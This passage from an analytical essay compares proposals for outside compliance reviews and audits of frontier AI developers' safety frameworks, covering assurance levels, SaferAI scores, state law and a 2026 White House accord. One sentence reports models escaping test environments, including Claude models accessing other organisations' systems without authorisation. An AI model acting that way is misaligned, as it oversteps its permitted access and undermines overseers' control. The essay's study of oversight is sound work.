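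The minimalist package does badly on all three benefits that Lidiard and his co-authors claim for reviews. An accounting firm could read the company's organisation charts and board minutes, the company could announce the review but keep the result to itself, and the next release would go ahead whatever the result. By their assessment, outsiders would get minimal assurance, and structural sources would be unlikely to reveal the late test. Employees who know nobody will look at their work have little extra reason to do it on time. Even the board would learn little, since many of the documents are its own. The package might still be useful as practice, but it also lets a company advertise a third-party review that tested almost nothing.

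The more ambitious package is a much better choice. The reviewer would probably discover the late test from the test report and the approval email, the public would learn the overall result, and the company would have to fix its testing process before the next release if it had named testing as a key area. Lidiard and his coauthors think that leading companies could manage either package in their first review. If so, a leading company seems to have little reason to choose the minimalist one.

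Even the comprehensive package omits the strongest options: a detailed public report, a delay until full compliance, and event-based reviews. The authors keep the detailed results private because publishing them would create security risks. They don't explain why the package stops at key areas rather than requiring full compliance, but they object more generally that full compliance is costly, unpopular with staff and very inflexible. Those are decent reasons, since few people would want a missing meeting note to block a release.

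The case for purely annual reviews is weaker. A company could keep the annual review and add a short one when a model first crosses a dangerous capability threshold. The short review would check only whether the company ran the required tests and put the promised safeguards in place. Homewood and colleagues argue that more frequent reviews may not be worth the extra cost, and that event-based reviews could burden a company with many models, but this approach wouldn't require a review of every release.

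## The paper's reception and outside auditing since 2025

When the compliance paper came out in May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission third-party compliance reviews. Anthropic's policy provided for one about once a year, limited to whether the company had followed its main procedures. Neither company appears to have published the results of a review since then, so there is still no public example of such a review's findings.

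The European Union was still drafting its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI at the time. Companies can sign the final Code, published that July, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. They must also assess their own compliance with the framework at least once a year. The regulator receives this self-assessment, whereas Homewood and colleagues wanted an outsider to assess compliance.

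### Reactions to the paper

The paper drew little direct response. The clearest public reaction came from BABL AI, an AI audit firm named in the paper as a possible reviewer. Werner (2025), in *BABL AI Recognized in Leading Study on Frontier AI Compliance Reviews*, announced on the firm's website that a "landmark academic paper" had placed it in a select group of firms able to conduct such reviews.

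The announcement does not mention that Homewood and colleagues rated AI audit firms lowest on handling sensitive information, or that they chose an evaluation firm when they paired a Big Four firm with a single specialist. BABL AI's welcome shows that at least one potential supplier of reviews liked the idea. The AI companies that would have to pay for reviews do not seem to have responded publicly.

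### From compliance reviews to audits

The most substantial follow-up was *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026. At least five of its 48 authors, including Homewood, had worked on the compliance paper, but Lidiard was not one of the 48. Only Brundage, the corresponding author, takes responsibility for every claim in the 2026 paper.

They want auditors to verify a company's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices. A compliance review uses only the first of those standards, the company's own policies. With the other two, an auditor could also report that a company whose framework requires only an annual memo does far less than other developers.

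The range of risks is also wider than in most safety frameworks, covering deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and what the authors call emergent social phenomena, such as addiction to AI. An auditor might therefore examine a risk that the company has made no promises about. They would also examine computing hardware, decision-making, and models that only the company's staff use, as well as released products, since a model can cause harm before any customer sees it.

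Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves:

- At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly speak about a particular system. The authors call this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally.
- AAL-2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the organisation. They want the leading developers to reach this level soon.
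- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company.

These levels don't correspond exactly to the three packages in the 2025 paper. The packages specify how much work a review involves, while the levels indicate how much confidence to place in the result. They differ most at the lowest tier. Under the minimalist package, reviewers examine the organisation's charts and board minutes but not its models, whereas AAL-1 auditors concentrate on a model and may learn little about the organisation. A company could pass an AAL-1 audit while its staff routinely ignored the safety framework. The two proposals are more similar at AAL-2, which would probably require much of the evidence in the more ambitious package.

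The later paper also has a better answer to lenient reviewing than reviewers' concern for their own reputations. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also suggest incentives for companies to be audited, such as requiring an audit for government contracts. The 2025 paper relied much more on companies volunteering.

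Several authors work for organisations that could carry out these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so some caution is in order. They acknowledge that auditing could become a checkbox exercise, and propose that someone fund independent checks on audit quality.

### What there is to check

An audit against best practice needs a measure of best practice, and the most detailed attempt at one comes from SaferAI, which also had an author on the compliance paper. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would still score only 54%.

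So much depends on the auditor's benchmark. Anthropic might compare well with its rivals but poorly with a nuclear operator. The paper accepts that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and it focuses more on whether commitments exist than on how good they are.

The oversight scores matter most here. Seven of the twelve frameworks got 0% for involving internal auditors. The median for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also 0%, with Anthropic at 75% and G42, Cohere and Microsoft at 25%. This weakens the 2025 paper's advice that an internal team should review compliance first, since many companies' published frameworks give no sign that such a team exists. Oversight should also be one of the easier areas to improve, since copying the best of their peers would take companies from a median of 20% on risk governance to 75%.

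Vague wording is as much of a problem as Homewood and colleagues feared. Companies often say they "may consider" an important action, such as pausing development, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision. Some have also weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear explanation. A compliance reviewer could then pass a company for keeping a commitment it had weakened the month before. A change log with reasons would help outsiders notice such changes but wouldn't prevent them.

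SaferAI's researchers conclude that the frameworks may be better understood as tools for companies' own use than as a way to hold companies to account. That description seems fair, but it isn't necessarily an argument against outside reviews. A report that half of a company's commitments are too vague to check would at least embarrass the company, and would probably encourage it to rewrite them.

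### The industry's narrower view

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, has described how its members use outside assessors. According to its report, assessors can confirm a company's own evaluations, test its safety claims by different methods, or supply expertise and staff that the company lacks.

Confirmation is closest to a compliance review. An assessor might rerun the company's tests, check whether they measure the right thing, or examine the reasoning that leads from the results to a decision. For a biological weapons test, they could ask whether questions about laboratory work cover the steps that experts think are hardest for an attacker. The report also mentions checking whether evaluations match internal requirements, which is a compliance question, though a small one. The assessment would not normally cover whether the manager who approved the release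 had read the results.

The Forum excludes broader auditing and regulatory compliance from its report, and says that outside assessments complement internal processes but do not replace them. It has some good reasons to be careful about outside testing. Few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, the field lacks technical standards, and even an exact repeat of a test can give different results because the models' outputs vary. These are much weaker objections to a compliance review, since establishing that a test took place two weeks late doesn't require a new technical standard.

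Under this approach, the company also decides when assessors would be useful and how deeply they should look. Brundage and colleagues complain that developers can already influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, usually through contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

### State law and the absence of federal law

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its successor, Senate Bill 53, only requires a large developer's published framework to describe how the company approaches using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its protections against them. A developer can meet this requirement without hiring a compliance reviewer.

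The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A reviewer's finding of noncompliance might be the first outside interpretation of a vague clause, and a court could later disagree with it. Companies may well want their lawyers to settle what the framework means before a review starts, which would be useful in itself.

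Other states have focused on narrower subjects, such as chatbots and automated decisions (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). President Donald Trump opposes new AI legislation, and Congress is at an impasse. The vice president has praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The main federal development on outside auditing has been a voluntary agreement.

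### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's adopted term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. First, a company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. Second, an internal team checks that those controls operate properly. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work. Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from all three and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

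The accord followed several incidents in which models got out of their test environments. Anthropic, for example, had reported four cases of Claude models accessing other organisations' systems without authorisation. There is no public evidence that the 2025 paper influenced the accord, and external auditors are so common in other industries that the drafters would hardly have needed the paper to think of using one.

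The accord contained no dates. The companies agreed to those at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. They agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a meeting of the board committee by the same date.

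The following table compares these arrangements with the six choices in the 2025 paper.

| Question | What the companies agreed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | An independent external auditor or evaluator | Qualifications, and what counts as independent |
| What evidence? | No stated terms of access | Which records, staff and models the auditor can examine |
| How to judge? | Whether the internal controls work | How demanding the standards for those controls must be |
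| What do outsiders learn? | No stated public report; the auditor reports to a board committee | Whether the public or the government sees the findings |
| What happens after a failure? | The committee ensures that the company fixes the problem | How quickly, and whether a release has to wait |
| When? | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | When the audit finishes and how often it recurs |

The accord is more ambitious than a compliance review in one respect, because its auditor is supposed to identify controls that don't work even when the company follows its framework perfectly. The accord also provides a way for findings to reach the board and requires somebody to act on them, while the paper's minimalist package allows the company to change nothing in response.

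But, oddly, the companies don't have to finish their minimum standards until a month after they hire the auditors who will need them. The standards are also "internal", so a company may be able to write itself an easy test, much as it could by drafting its own control framework. Auditors who start early enough might be able to object, if their contracts let them.

It isn't clear what the auditors will do. According to the quoted statement, the companies will form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", which could describe the job of either or both. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) includes a list of deadlines that gives the monitoring to the internal team and says only that the company will hire an auditor. An auditor who monitors a model day by day is helping to run the controls, and so is badly placed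 to give an independent opinion on them.

The accord also does not guarantee a check on whether a company follows its own safety framework, which was the 2025 paper's starting point. The board committee will review compliance with the accord, and the auditor will assess the controls, but neither task necessarily includes compliance with the framework. The simplest way for a company to get that review out of the accord, at little extra cost, would be to treat its framework as one of the controls. This would not cover G42, Microsoft or Cohere, which have published frameworks but did not sign the accord.

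### Criticism of the accord

The most specific criticism comes from Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped design its controls and agree with it on a narrow scope, and customers might take the favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system.

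Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, work to defined criteria, and submit to independent quality review, with accreditation where appropriate. Schellman would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms like itself, but the argument is sound and closely matches what Homewood and colleagues said about reviewers that sell other services. Desai also warns that expensive assessments could exclude smaller developers, a warning that doesn't serve Schellman's interest in selling more of them.

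Defenders of the accord can reply that it is only a beginning. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it "a start", and the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The accord also says that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it a positive step in many ways that leaves other questions unanswered. This defence would be more convincing if rules on independence came before the first contracts, because once six companies have each hired an auditor on their own terms, they will have less reason to agree on stricter ones.

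Others doubt that any voluntary arrangement will be enough. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that the accord names no auditors and isn't legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race can reduce the risks, according to Duball. He is probably right that an audit won't stop a company determined to release a dangerous model. But liability and regulation also depend on somebody finding out what happened inside the company, and an auditor is one of the few outsiders who can do that.

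Trump questioned outside scrutiny, telling reporters that it is very hard for somebody to come and get into these models because they are so complex. That is a reasonable worry about technical evaluations, but it matters less for checking whether a company follows its own procedures. Duball also relates a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' security months before the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the report, executives called for faster testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks. A reviewer would have needed those emails and some interviews to discover this, and could have reported it to the board without looking inside a model.
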